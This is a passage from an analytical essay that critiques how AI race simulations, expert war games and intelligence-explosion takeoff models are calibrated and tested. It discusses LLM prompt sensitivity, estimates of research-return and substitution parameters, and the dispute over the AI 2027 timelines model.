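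The experiments with more players do not show whether adding a competitor makes a race safer. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 per cent. But the players share a fixed benefit each round, so adding players also changes the payoffs. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 point a round in a two-player race and loses 0.2 points a round in a five-player race.

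### The same game in different words

A language model may play the same game differently when it is presented differently, whereas a written rule would not. Pham and colleagues kept the rules fixed, told the game through eight different stories and replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The largest change in Unsafe play was 34 percentage points. When P meant Safe, six of the stories led to different play from a plain version of the game, but when Q meant Safe, none did. These tests again used the small Qwen model, which failed the comprehension test, and the choice of letters was not fully separated from the order of the repetitions. The tests show that the model's output depended on the presentation, but not that the presentation changed its strategy in a game it understood.

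Newer models provide stronger evidence. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, used the same payoffs as the two-developer example near the start, with "cooperate" and "defect" in place of Safe and Unsafe. Two copies of a model played a ten-round game 30 times with each version of the prompt. Every version told the players to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and only the layout of that instruction changed.

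With GPT-5.2, players described in a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those described in a paragraph. A researcher who used paragraphs would therefore have seen players cooperate at least 76 per cent of the time, while one who used lists would have seen at most 24 per cent. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the program displayed past moves made little difference to GPT-5.2, so it would have been hard to predict which details mattered.

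Some sensitivity is acceptable. In a second simulation, 100 social media users posted about whether governments should regulate AI. They split into like-minded groups more strongly when the network already connected people who agreed. Ye and colleagues treat this as information about where the result applies, because real networks differ in the same way. By contrast, bullet points in a role prompt correspond to nothing in an AI company, so a result that depends on them is an artefact.

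Defenders of these simulations reply that every empirical method, including surveys and ordinary agent-based models, is sensitive to something. Ye and colleagues agree, but point out that other fields have developed standard checks for their weaknesses. They would ask only for modest checks when a simulation is used to suggest a hypothesis, and for the most demanding ones when it is used to support a policy. Even the most demanding robustness checks cannot replace a comparison with people, because DeepSeek's result, though stable, may be unlike anything people do.

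### A procedure with four checks

Researchers can turn Pham and colleagues' audit into a procedure for any simulation in which language models play people. The order of the steps matters because a failure at one makes the results of later steps hard to interpret.

1. Test the game engine without a language model. Feed it fixed sequences of moves and compare the results with a calculation by hand. In the invented race, it should put A on 6 steps and B on 5, and give A a 24 per cent chance of a setback.
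2. Test comprehension, using the exact model and prompts that the simulation will use. Ask about positions and expected payoffs as well as rules, and set the pass mark beforehand. If the model fails, let the program supply the missing figures and test again. This may change how the model plays. When Pham and colleagues gave a model a card showing the immediate consequences of each move, Unsafe play went from 52.0 to 60.8 per cent, though the margins of error overlap.
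3. Reword the game without changing it. Vary the layout, story, labels and order of instructions, combine each set of labels with each story, and run every version many times. Then report the whole range of results. If a fine works in one layout and fails in another, the simulation has no answer about the fine.
4. Have people play the same game, and compare more than the average. The comparison should cover the variety of play and the responses to risk and to rivals, with equal numbers of people and simulated players.

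A simulation that passes all four supports a claim about how people like those participants would play that game. Extending the claim to company boards requires the same additional evidence that a laboratory experiment would need.

### When the actors are AI systems

The fourth check changes if the actors being modelled are AI systems. A company might let AI agents divide computing power between projects, negotiate with suppliers or decide which experiments to run. A language model in such a simulation is an example of what is being studied, so its differences from people are not a reason to reject it. If it loses track of the position or reacts to bullet points, that may be the behaviour the modeller needs to know about.

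The simulation then has to reproduce the real system closely, with the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same tools. Its results should be compared with records of what the real agents do at work. A model playing a chief executive doesn't meet this standard, because it is imitating a person. Results from one version also can't be assumed to hold for the next. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano come from the same company, yet the first played Unsafe 17 per cent of the time and the second 54 per cent.

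### Games with human experts

Human players avoid many of these problems because they can keep track of the game, they differ from one another, and some have worked in government or at a technology company. The best-documented game about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017. Players play elected officials and their AI advisers, or chief executives and their teams, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

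*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game whose standard version has two teams representing states and two representing technology companies. In each turn, every team writes up to two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances depend on others. No team knows what the others have chosen. The facilitator then decides the outcomes of all the actions together and tracks each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

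The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. An expert in eliciting judgements questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had learned. The facilitators concluded that races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and states are hard to reconcile. Teams often reached international agreements, but these came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

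These are recollections by people who also helped design the game and write the paper. Facilitators decide what happens when a team tries something the rules don't cover. If a facilitator believes that countries will cheat on a treaty nobody can inspect, treaties will tend to fail in that facilitator's games, and the failures will look like a finding. Larger war games sometimes use a "white cell", a group whose only job is to judge the results of actions. Two white cells could rule separately on the same moves, which would show how much the results depend on the judge.

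The game's purpose affects the evidence too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as primarily a teaching exercise, meant both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, they say they deliberately made technical progress fast. The game therefore cannot be evidence that AI will advance rapidly, although the paper's conclusions include the potential for rapid change. People who attend a workshop on AI futures are also not a random sample of officials and executives. They may arrive expecting a race, and they risk nothing if they start one.

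Small numbers limit the conclusions further. The preprint reports that no team delayed deployment. Even if all 43 games were independent, zero delays would be compatible with a true delay rate of about 7 per cent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues documented only 17 of the games, and zero delays in 17 games would be compatible with a rate of about 16 per cent. The games were not independent, because they shared facilitators and most of their rules. A team may also have pressed on because the session was about to end, and a real company can't count on such an ending.

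The organisers would need to change one rule at a time to find out what causes an outcome. They could assign half the groups to a version in which states can inspect each other's data centres, keep everything else the same, and count how many agreements last. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention policy games of roughly this type, which compare decisions under different conditions, but their 43 games were not such an experiment.

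The best defence of Intelligence Rising is that it can uncover overlooked possibilities, which doesn't require estimating how often they occur. If a team finds a treaty loophole that the drafters missed, a single session is enough, because lawyers can then check whether the loophole exists in the real text. Written models are bad at finding such loopholes because their actors choose only from the modeller's list of actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly argue that the game's unlimited range of actions makes it useful for exploring plausible futures. They also cite the oil company Shell, which used scenarios to plan ahead and coped with the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. That one famous success is weak evidence of how often such exercises help.

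The game's other benefit is training, which does not require it to predict anything. An official who has responded to a simulated AI crisis may react faster to a real one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave the effect on participants to separate work. A good test would give a new crisis exercise some months later to officials who had played the game and officials who had not, and have assessors compare their decisions without knowing who had played.

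## Estimating the parameters of takeoff models

Takeoff models usually have no players, so nobody can test them by watching people or chatbots play. Their results depend on a few parameters, such as how quickly software improvements get harder to find. A modeller can measure a parameter, borrow it from research on another industry, or guess it. The best-known takeoff models contain parameters of all three kinds, and some of the guesses change the results by decades.

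### The core loop

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI gets out of a given stock of chips, and R for research effort. Most takeoff models use an equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort can achieve. (This β has nothing to do with the intensity of selection in race games, which happens to share the letter.)

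While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r = λ/β being above 1. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

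Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, twice as long as in the earlier example. The same ten doublings then take about 6.3 years if r is 1.2 (β = 0.83) and 24.6 years if r is 0.8 (β = 1.25).

If r stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after about 9.2 years. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept this in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and add that nobody knows how much progress is possible before r falls.

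The pace also depends on λ. With λ at 0.5, ten doublings take 7.8 years at r = 1.2 and 15.2 years at r = 0.8, so the gap between the two cases is much smaller. The choice of λ also affects a prominent result from Chan and colleagues, who calculate that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and use averages of published estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but other modellers usually cap λ at 1 because researchers get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months instead of 17.

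### Measuring r

No laboratory has yet fully automated its research, so researchers estimate r from years in which people did the work. If efficiency and research effort both grew at steady rates, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates r from recent data. His central estimates are that efficiency doubles every 9.0 months and the staff of leading laboratories doubles every 9.7 months, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He pooled four estimates of efficiency growth, which give different values of r when each is divided by the same growth in staff.

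| Evidence on efficiency | Growth per year | r from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to classify images at a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
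| Gains in language-model training that do not depend on the size of the training run | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from researchers who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it would have helped a small training run as much as a large one. The rest depended on companies building ever larger models. If the stock of chips stopped growing, new ideas of that type might bring much less, and the r that matters for a software explosion would be lower than estimates from historical data. More optimistically, companies may have looked for ideas that work at large scale because they were scaling up, and with fixed hardware they would have looked for others. The historical data cannot show whether progress would slow in this way.

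Other estimates differ because researchers chose different fields and different proxies for research effort. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted the people who had published papers in a field. If the field is defined too narrowly, the count misses outsiders whose ideas helped, and the estimate of r is wrong if their number grew at a different rate from that of the people counted. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. Forethought, a research organisation, published a range for several fields in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and an estimate based on image recognition in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Tadepalli collected the figures.

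| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

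Some of the ranges are 90 per cent intervals and some are 95 per cent, but four of the six include values both below and above 1. Most of these studies therefore do not establish whether the doublings in the worked example would get faster or slower.

Chan and colleagues list further reasons to doubt the estimates, which could be too high or too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Nearly all of them measure how efficiently a company can train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently the company can run the model. The equation comes from industries that improved by a few per cent a year, and it may not hold at a hundred times that speed.

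### When AI does only part of the research

The simple loop starts when AI takes over everything. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop could sustain itself before then. They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Two successive versions of Claude Opus were one point apart on this scale. A one-point gain takes roughly 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. They put the returns to research at 1 because efficiency, research staff and computing power have all roughly tripled each year. This means that 15 per cent more efficiency takes 15 per cent more research effort. Progress would therefore sustain itself if each one-point gain made research at least 15 per cent more productive.

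Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent, based on Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold gain in productivity, spread over 16 points of progress. They think fourfold is too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

I would not rely on that conclusion, because the same paper cites a newer estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the returns to research rise to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the paper's 9 per cent. Research effort may also have grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again, but nobody outside the companies has the figures to tell whether it has.

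Tadepalli adds a second condition for an explosion. If AI cannot do some research tasks, people have to do them, and those tasks hold up the rest of the work however many AI researchers a company can run. An explosion then requires AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough, as well as an r above 1. He measures this with the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. This gives a second ratio, which must also reach 1. His central estimate for it is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. When he drew all his inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws.

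### Computing power as a second input

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Whether that would stop an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is the percentage by which a company minimising its costs raises its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing experiments, but if it is below 1, each input is of little use without the other.

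A common formula for combining the two inputs shows how much this matters. If the inputs have equal weight, computing power is fixed and σ is below 1, adding unlimited researchers can raise research effort by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Greatest possible speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| 0.61 | 3-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.87 | 102-fold |
| 1 or more | No limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, reports a limit of about 30 when σ is 0.83. Raising σ to 0.87 triples the limit, yet that difference is far too small to detect in current data. Davidson also quotes the research group Epoch AI, which knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter".

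Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. They gathered data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From the size of that response, they estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that researchers and computing power are good substitutes.

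They then changed one assumption. Useful experiments may have to grow along with the best models, in which case a laboratory's research depends on how many near-frontier experiments it can run, rather than on its total computing power. Under this assumption, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, and the estimate of σ from the same 27 observations is −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

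If σ is above 1, the core loop's condition for an explosion is still r above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

Neither specification is clearly better. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first, but if the first were right, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left σ roughly unchanged, and it didn't. The second has a weakness in its data that seems to me more serious. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could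 run was constant, in a regression meant to show how companies use experiments. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same, but nobody knows whether it did. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs.

More efficient software may also avoid the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency doubles both the AI workforce and the number of useful experiments, the condition returns to r above 1, whatever the value of σ. This doesn't help if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, because the same software also increases the effective size of those runs. The dispute is then about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments,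 which a laboratory could test.

Several modellers set σ to exactly 1, between these cases, because it is convenient. An explosion then requires r to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which covers technology in general, takes a labour share of 0.7 from figures on US research spending, so r would have to exceed 1.4. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa puts the share for AI research between 0.12 and 0.35, based on other models and on asking around. With his range, r would have to exceed at least 2.9, which is above every central estimate in the table. The same value of r can therefore produce an explosion with the economy-wide share but not with Kwa's.

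### Where three large models got their numbers

Davidson published a takeoff model in 2023 that set the pattern for later ones. He divided research on software and on chips into many tasks and assumed that AI takes over more of them as there is a rise in its effective compute, which is training computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Automated tasks speed up research, which raises effective compute further. Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, keeps this structure and adds an economy, in which AI generates revenue that investors spend on more chip factories.

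Both models need an estimate of how much computing power would be enough to train an AI that can do everything people can, and both start from estimates of the computing done by the human brain. They also need a value for the gap, the increase in effective compute that takes AI from doing a fifth of tasks to doing all of them. This value is a forecast, because nobody has seen that increase happen. The elasticity of substitution between tasks comes from economics. According to Tadepalli, models of this type use values between 0.5 and 0.67, drawn from studies of how whole economies substitute machines for workers. GATE uses 0.61, and Tadepalli adopted the same value because he had no better one. It may be a fair guess, but the studies behind it concern factories and offices, and don't directly show whether an AI laboratory can replace an experiment with careful thought.

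The *AI Futures Model*, released by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in December 2025, bases its forecast on benchmarks rather than comparisons with the brain. It describes three stages, in which AI first automates coding, then automates "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally improves itself without human help. It dates the first stage by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the task length at which AI could replace a company's programmers. After that, the speed of progress depends mainly on how much better the best researchers are than typical ones at picking experiments, how quickly AI gains the same skill, and how fast ideas get harder to find.

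| Model | Based on measurements | Borrowed from economics | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Past growth of computing power and algorithms | Growth equation; substitution between tasks | Computing power needed for human-level AI; gap between partial and full automation |
| GATE (2025) | Past growth of computing power and algorithms | Growth equation; substitution between tasks; the wider economy | Computing power needed for human-level AI; gap between partial and full automation |
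| AI Futures Model (2025) | Time horizons; past growth of computing power; past speed of AI through the human range on various tests | Growth equation; formula for combining labour and computing power | Time horizon needed to replace programmers; whether the trend bends upwards; value of research taste |

The AI Futures Project states that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses".

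### How much the guesses matter

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and measures how much the output changes. In the AI Futures Model, one of the most influential inputs determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that with his other settings unchanged, assuming a plain exponential trend delays fully automated coding by five years, to 2034. If the trend also follows its faster recent pace, the date becomes 2030. Kwa reports that changing this parameter alone can move the date much further, from 2028 to 2049.

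The later stages are just as uncertain. With the AI Futures Project's median settings, improvements in research taste alone would not cause an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. But in 38 per cent of the simulations, the doublings get faster. Whether they do is the project's equivalent of whether r is above 1, and its simulations leave that about as uncertain as the published estimates of r do.

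Kwa responded by building a smaller model, with 8 parameters instead of the 33 he counts in the AI Futures Model. He left out time horizons and research taste, and assumed that AI never quite automates the last tasks. The median date at which AI can do 99 per cent of AI research was still in 2032. Two inputs, β and how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks, moved that date much more than the others. Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification, which is reasonable as far as the model's structure is concerned. But he describes his settings as "basically educated guesses", taken partly from other models of the same kind, so the agreement between the dates is weak evidence that either is right.

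Sensitivity analysis also misses whatever a model leaves out, since it varies only the parameters the model has. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about three hours reviewing GATE's technical report. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he praises its treatment of how AI earnings pay for new chip factories. But as far as he could tell, GATE effectively ignores the possibility that AIs could become faster or better researchers than people, an omission he calls fatal. When he ran the model, its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he thought most likely, and he suspected that no choice of parameters would reproduce his view. He noted that he might have misread some of the report. If he is right, GATE's range of outcomes reflects the modelers' uncertainty only within a structure that excludes the fastest scenarios.

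When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier AI 2027 timelines model, its expected date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. Changes to the modelling accounted for more of that shift than new evidence did.

### When history fits every answer

These disputes may be hard to settle by asking which parameter values reproduce the past, a test that financial modellers have learned to distrust. In *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, Platt and Gebbie (2016) studied a simulated stock market with two kinds of trader. Slow traders either follow recent price movements or bet that the price will return to the share's underlying value, and they switch towards whichever strategy has been more profitable. Fast traders act only when the price jumps by more than a certain amount. The simulation reproduces known patterns in real markets, such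 as the way turbulent periods cluster together, but Platt and Gebbie could not determine many of its parameters from Johannesburg Stock Exchange trading records.

To estimate a model's parameters, a modeller scores each set of values by how closely the model's output matches the data. The parameters are identifiable if there is a single best score, at the true values. If the scores instead form a long flat ridge, many different sets of values fit equally well, which modellers call parameter degeneracy. A simulation can then match the data even though its parameters, and any conclusions that depend on them, are arbitrary.

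Steady exponential growth has the same effect on takeoff models. Suppose that efficiency, research staff and computing power all triple every year, roughly as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Because staff and computing power both triple, research effort triples too, whatever the value of σ. The historical record then implies an r of 1 but is consistent with any σ. It can't determine λ and β either, because doubling both doesn't change the fit.

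In each row below, AI takes over all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. λ and β are both 1, researchers and computing power have equal weight, and the AI workforce starts at the level of the human workforce it replaces. Every row fits the past perfectly.

| Elasticity of substitution | Time for a thousandfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Computing power not needed for research | 6.3 years |
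| σ = 2.58 | 15 years |
| σ = 1 | 56 years |
| σ = 0.83 | 117 years |
| σ = 0 | About 930 years |

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates correspond to 15 and about 930 years. With frozen chips, the number of frontier experiments also stays fixed. More years of smooth growth would not narrow the gap, even if measured precisely. The data are informative only when staff and computing power do not move together, which is why Whitfill and Wu looked at relative prices.

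### Stated guesses and better measurements

Readers can replace the guesses in the AI Futures Project's model with their own on the project's website. This gives the project a good answer to anyone who dismisses the model as guesswork, and it is much the same as Epstein's case for explicit models. For example, the disagreement between Kwa and the AI Futures Project over a single parameter would have been hard to find if each had published only a date.

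The percentages that takeoff models produce depend partly on guesses about their parameters. Forethought gave each of its parameters a log-uniform distribution, which gives each doubling within the range equal probability, and ran the model many times. If r has such a distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, the range Tadepalli lists for that report, it is above 1 in 58 per cent of runs. Lowering the bottom of the range to 0.2 reduces that figure to 44 per cent, even though no fact about AI has changed. Tadepalli is right to warn that his own figure of 49 per cent is a share of draws from ranges he chose, not the probability of an explosion. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is similarly cautious about his results. He moved the median date for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032 by hand, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model that he hadn't found.

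Such simulations are better used to find out what to measure. Tadepalli calculated how much of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs would disappear if each input on its own were known exactly. The growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45 per cent, his five other inputs together account for 24 per cent, and the rest depends on combinations of inputs. The most useful data would therefore show how much less computing power the best models need each year for the same work, especially since 2024, when public figures become scarce. Researchers should measure this at several scales, because gains that appear only in ever larger training runs would not continue on a fixed stock of chips.

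Companies already hold much of the other evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outsiders have almost no data on the last of these. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Companies could also run randomised trials in which some staff use a new model and others use its predecessor. These trials would directly measure how much research each step in capability adds, which Cunningham and colleagues had to infer from a survey of engineers.

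The elasticity of substitution needs its own experiment. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve the data. Ideally, a laboratory would randomly assign its teams different amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though AI systems could replace some of the staff. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper first step, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would only be opinions, but these managers regularly decide whether to spend money on researchers or chips.

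## Testing forecasts against data the model has not seen

A takeoff model predicts dates and growth rates, which anyone can eventually compare with what happens, without access to a company's files. Testing the model against the past is much less informative, because its builders already knew what had happened when they chose the equations.

### Two curves that agree until it matters

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 6 months, three doublings take 18 months and ten take 60. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, three doublings take about 16.3 months (6 + 5.4 + 4.86) and ten take about 39. In this second case, the total time approaches but never exceeds 60 months, however many doublings there are, so the curve becomes infinite at month 60.

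| Month | Growth with steady doublings | Growth if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 24 | 16-fold | 29-fold |
| 36 | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| 48 | 256-fold | About 40,000-fold |
| 60 | 1,024-fold | Infinite |

In practice the curves are even harder to tell apart than in the first row, because a forecaster who believes in steady doublings will choose the doubling time that best fits the data. A steady curve with a doubling time of 5.3 months stays within about 11 per cent of the accelerating one for the first 18 months. By month 48 it is too low by a factor of about 75.

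No current measurement of AI's abilities is accurate to within 11 per cent. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's time horizons, which depend on how long people take to complete each task. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Errors like this shift the results for all the models in the same direction, so they affect the trend less, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But the two curves differ only by a change of 10 per cent from one doubling to the next.

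Computing power, staff and software efficiency have grown together, so even if the shape of the curve were clear, it would be hard to identify its cause from the data. A model that includes all three, along with help from AI itself, has enough adjustable parameters to fit almost any smooth trend, and so can easily overfit.

### How the AI 2027 model used METR's data

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent. Its supporting timelines model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI as productive as a leading company's coding staff would be if every coder matched the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.

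The simpler of the model's two methods started from METR's stricter time horizons, which require the AI to succeed 80 per cent of the time. It set the current horizon at 15 minutes and the doubling time at 4.5 months. The forecasters put roughly 40 per cent of their probability on steady doublings and another 40 per cent on doublings that each took 10 per cent less time than the last. Eli Lifland set the horizon for a superhuman coder at ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic set it at six weeks. Whichever curve it used, the model then shortened the predicted time to reach the chosen horizon, to allow for AI speeding up research.

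In the second method, which they preferred, the forecasters first estimated when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. They then did a shorter time-horizon calculation and added guesses for how long AI would take to overcome several remaining obstacles, such as working on very large programs.

### What titotal found

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal rebuilt the curves from the description and the code. With these settings, the accelerating curve becomes infinite after 45 months (4.5/0.1), wherever it starts and whatever horizon the forecaster requires.

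A calculation that leaves out the speed-up from AI research shows the effect. Lifland's required horizon is 80 times Jurkovic's, which makes his date 28 months later with steady doublings but about 8 months later on the accelerating curve. Cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, delays Jurkovic's date by only about 15 months. When a Reddit user made that change in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still in the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

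The example shows that, on this curve, the date depended heavily on the 10 per cent figure and only a little on METR's measurement of what AI could do in 2025. The original model included no margin of error for the 10 per cent. It is fair to reply that nobody starts from nanoseconds, and that a curve can be a good approximation for a few years even if it later becomes infinite.

The model's builders gave several reasons for the accelerating curve, and titotal thought all of them weak. One was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. If so, older models were finished earlier than their release dates suggest, and the true trend is slower. Another was that horizons had recently grown faster, but this could equally reflect a one-off jump or a new steady rate. The most substantial reason was that long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do, so moving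 from week-long to year-long tasks might require few new skills. titotal asked for a measurement of this difference.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range each doubling of task length adds roughly the same difficulty. A modest improvement can therefore carry an AI quickly from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks, which would appear as an acceleration in the time horizon that need not continue. The result does not support the idea that each successive doubling is easier, at least over the task lengths in the data. The result also cannot establish whether a year-long task is much harder than a month-long one.

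titotal also found places where the published account and the program disagreed. The account showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used a range of dates entered by each forecaster. These ranges differed from the fitted curve's and from each other. (titotal at first wrote that the account omitted the ranges, then corrected this because a table listed them.) The team also shared a graph as the model's prediction, though the model had not produced it. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier, but the code used 10 per cent.

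Two further exercises come closer to a test on unseen data. In the first, titotal ran the model backwards. The model implied that AI progress was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools over that period was 3 to 30 per cent. In the second, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one had become infinite and the other had reached a horizon of a few months. When titotal added curves that left out some of the data for plausible reasons, the predicted dates for superhuman coding ranged from less than a year away to never.

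### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They withdrew the argument about release dates, agreed that the graph did not represent the model, and accepted that the RE-Bench step might not belong in it. They also promised to clarify that their "exponential" case accelerates once AI helps with research.

They did not accept that these faults overturned the conclusion. An updated version of the model still gave a roughly 25 to 40 per cent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Even without any built-in acceleration, the chance was above 10 per cent if one accepted the rest of the model. They defended using judgement where no data existed, because leaving out an important factor is also a guess about its size. They also thought the model was the least bad one available.

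The last defence is reasonable for someone who has to choose a number, but a forecast can be better than its rivals and still be unreliable. The case for judgement is stronger, although readers could easily mistake judgement for extrapolation, and Lifland accepted that people could get the wrong impression.

They had less to say about the backward run. They had not yet examined that part of the critique closely, and the speed-up from AI research seemed intuitively reasonable to them.

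### Five years later, then sooner again

That speed-up was the largest single source of the next revision. The April 2025 model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder with every parameter at its median and the accelerating curve switched on. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave December 2031. The team traced the difference to four changes.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before full coding automation | About 2 years |
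| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as an input to research | About 1 year |

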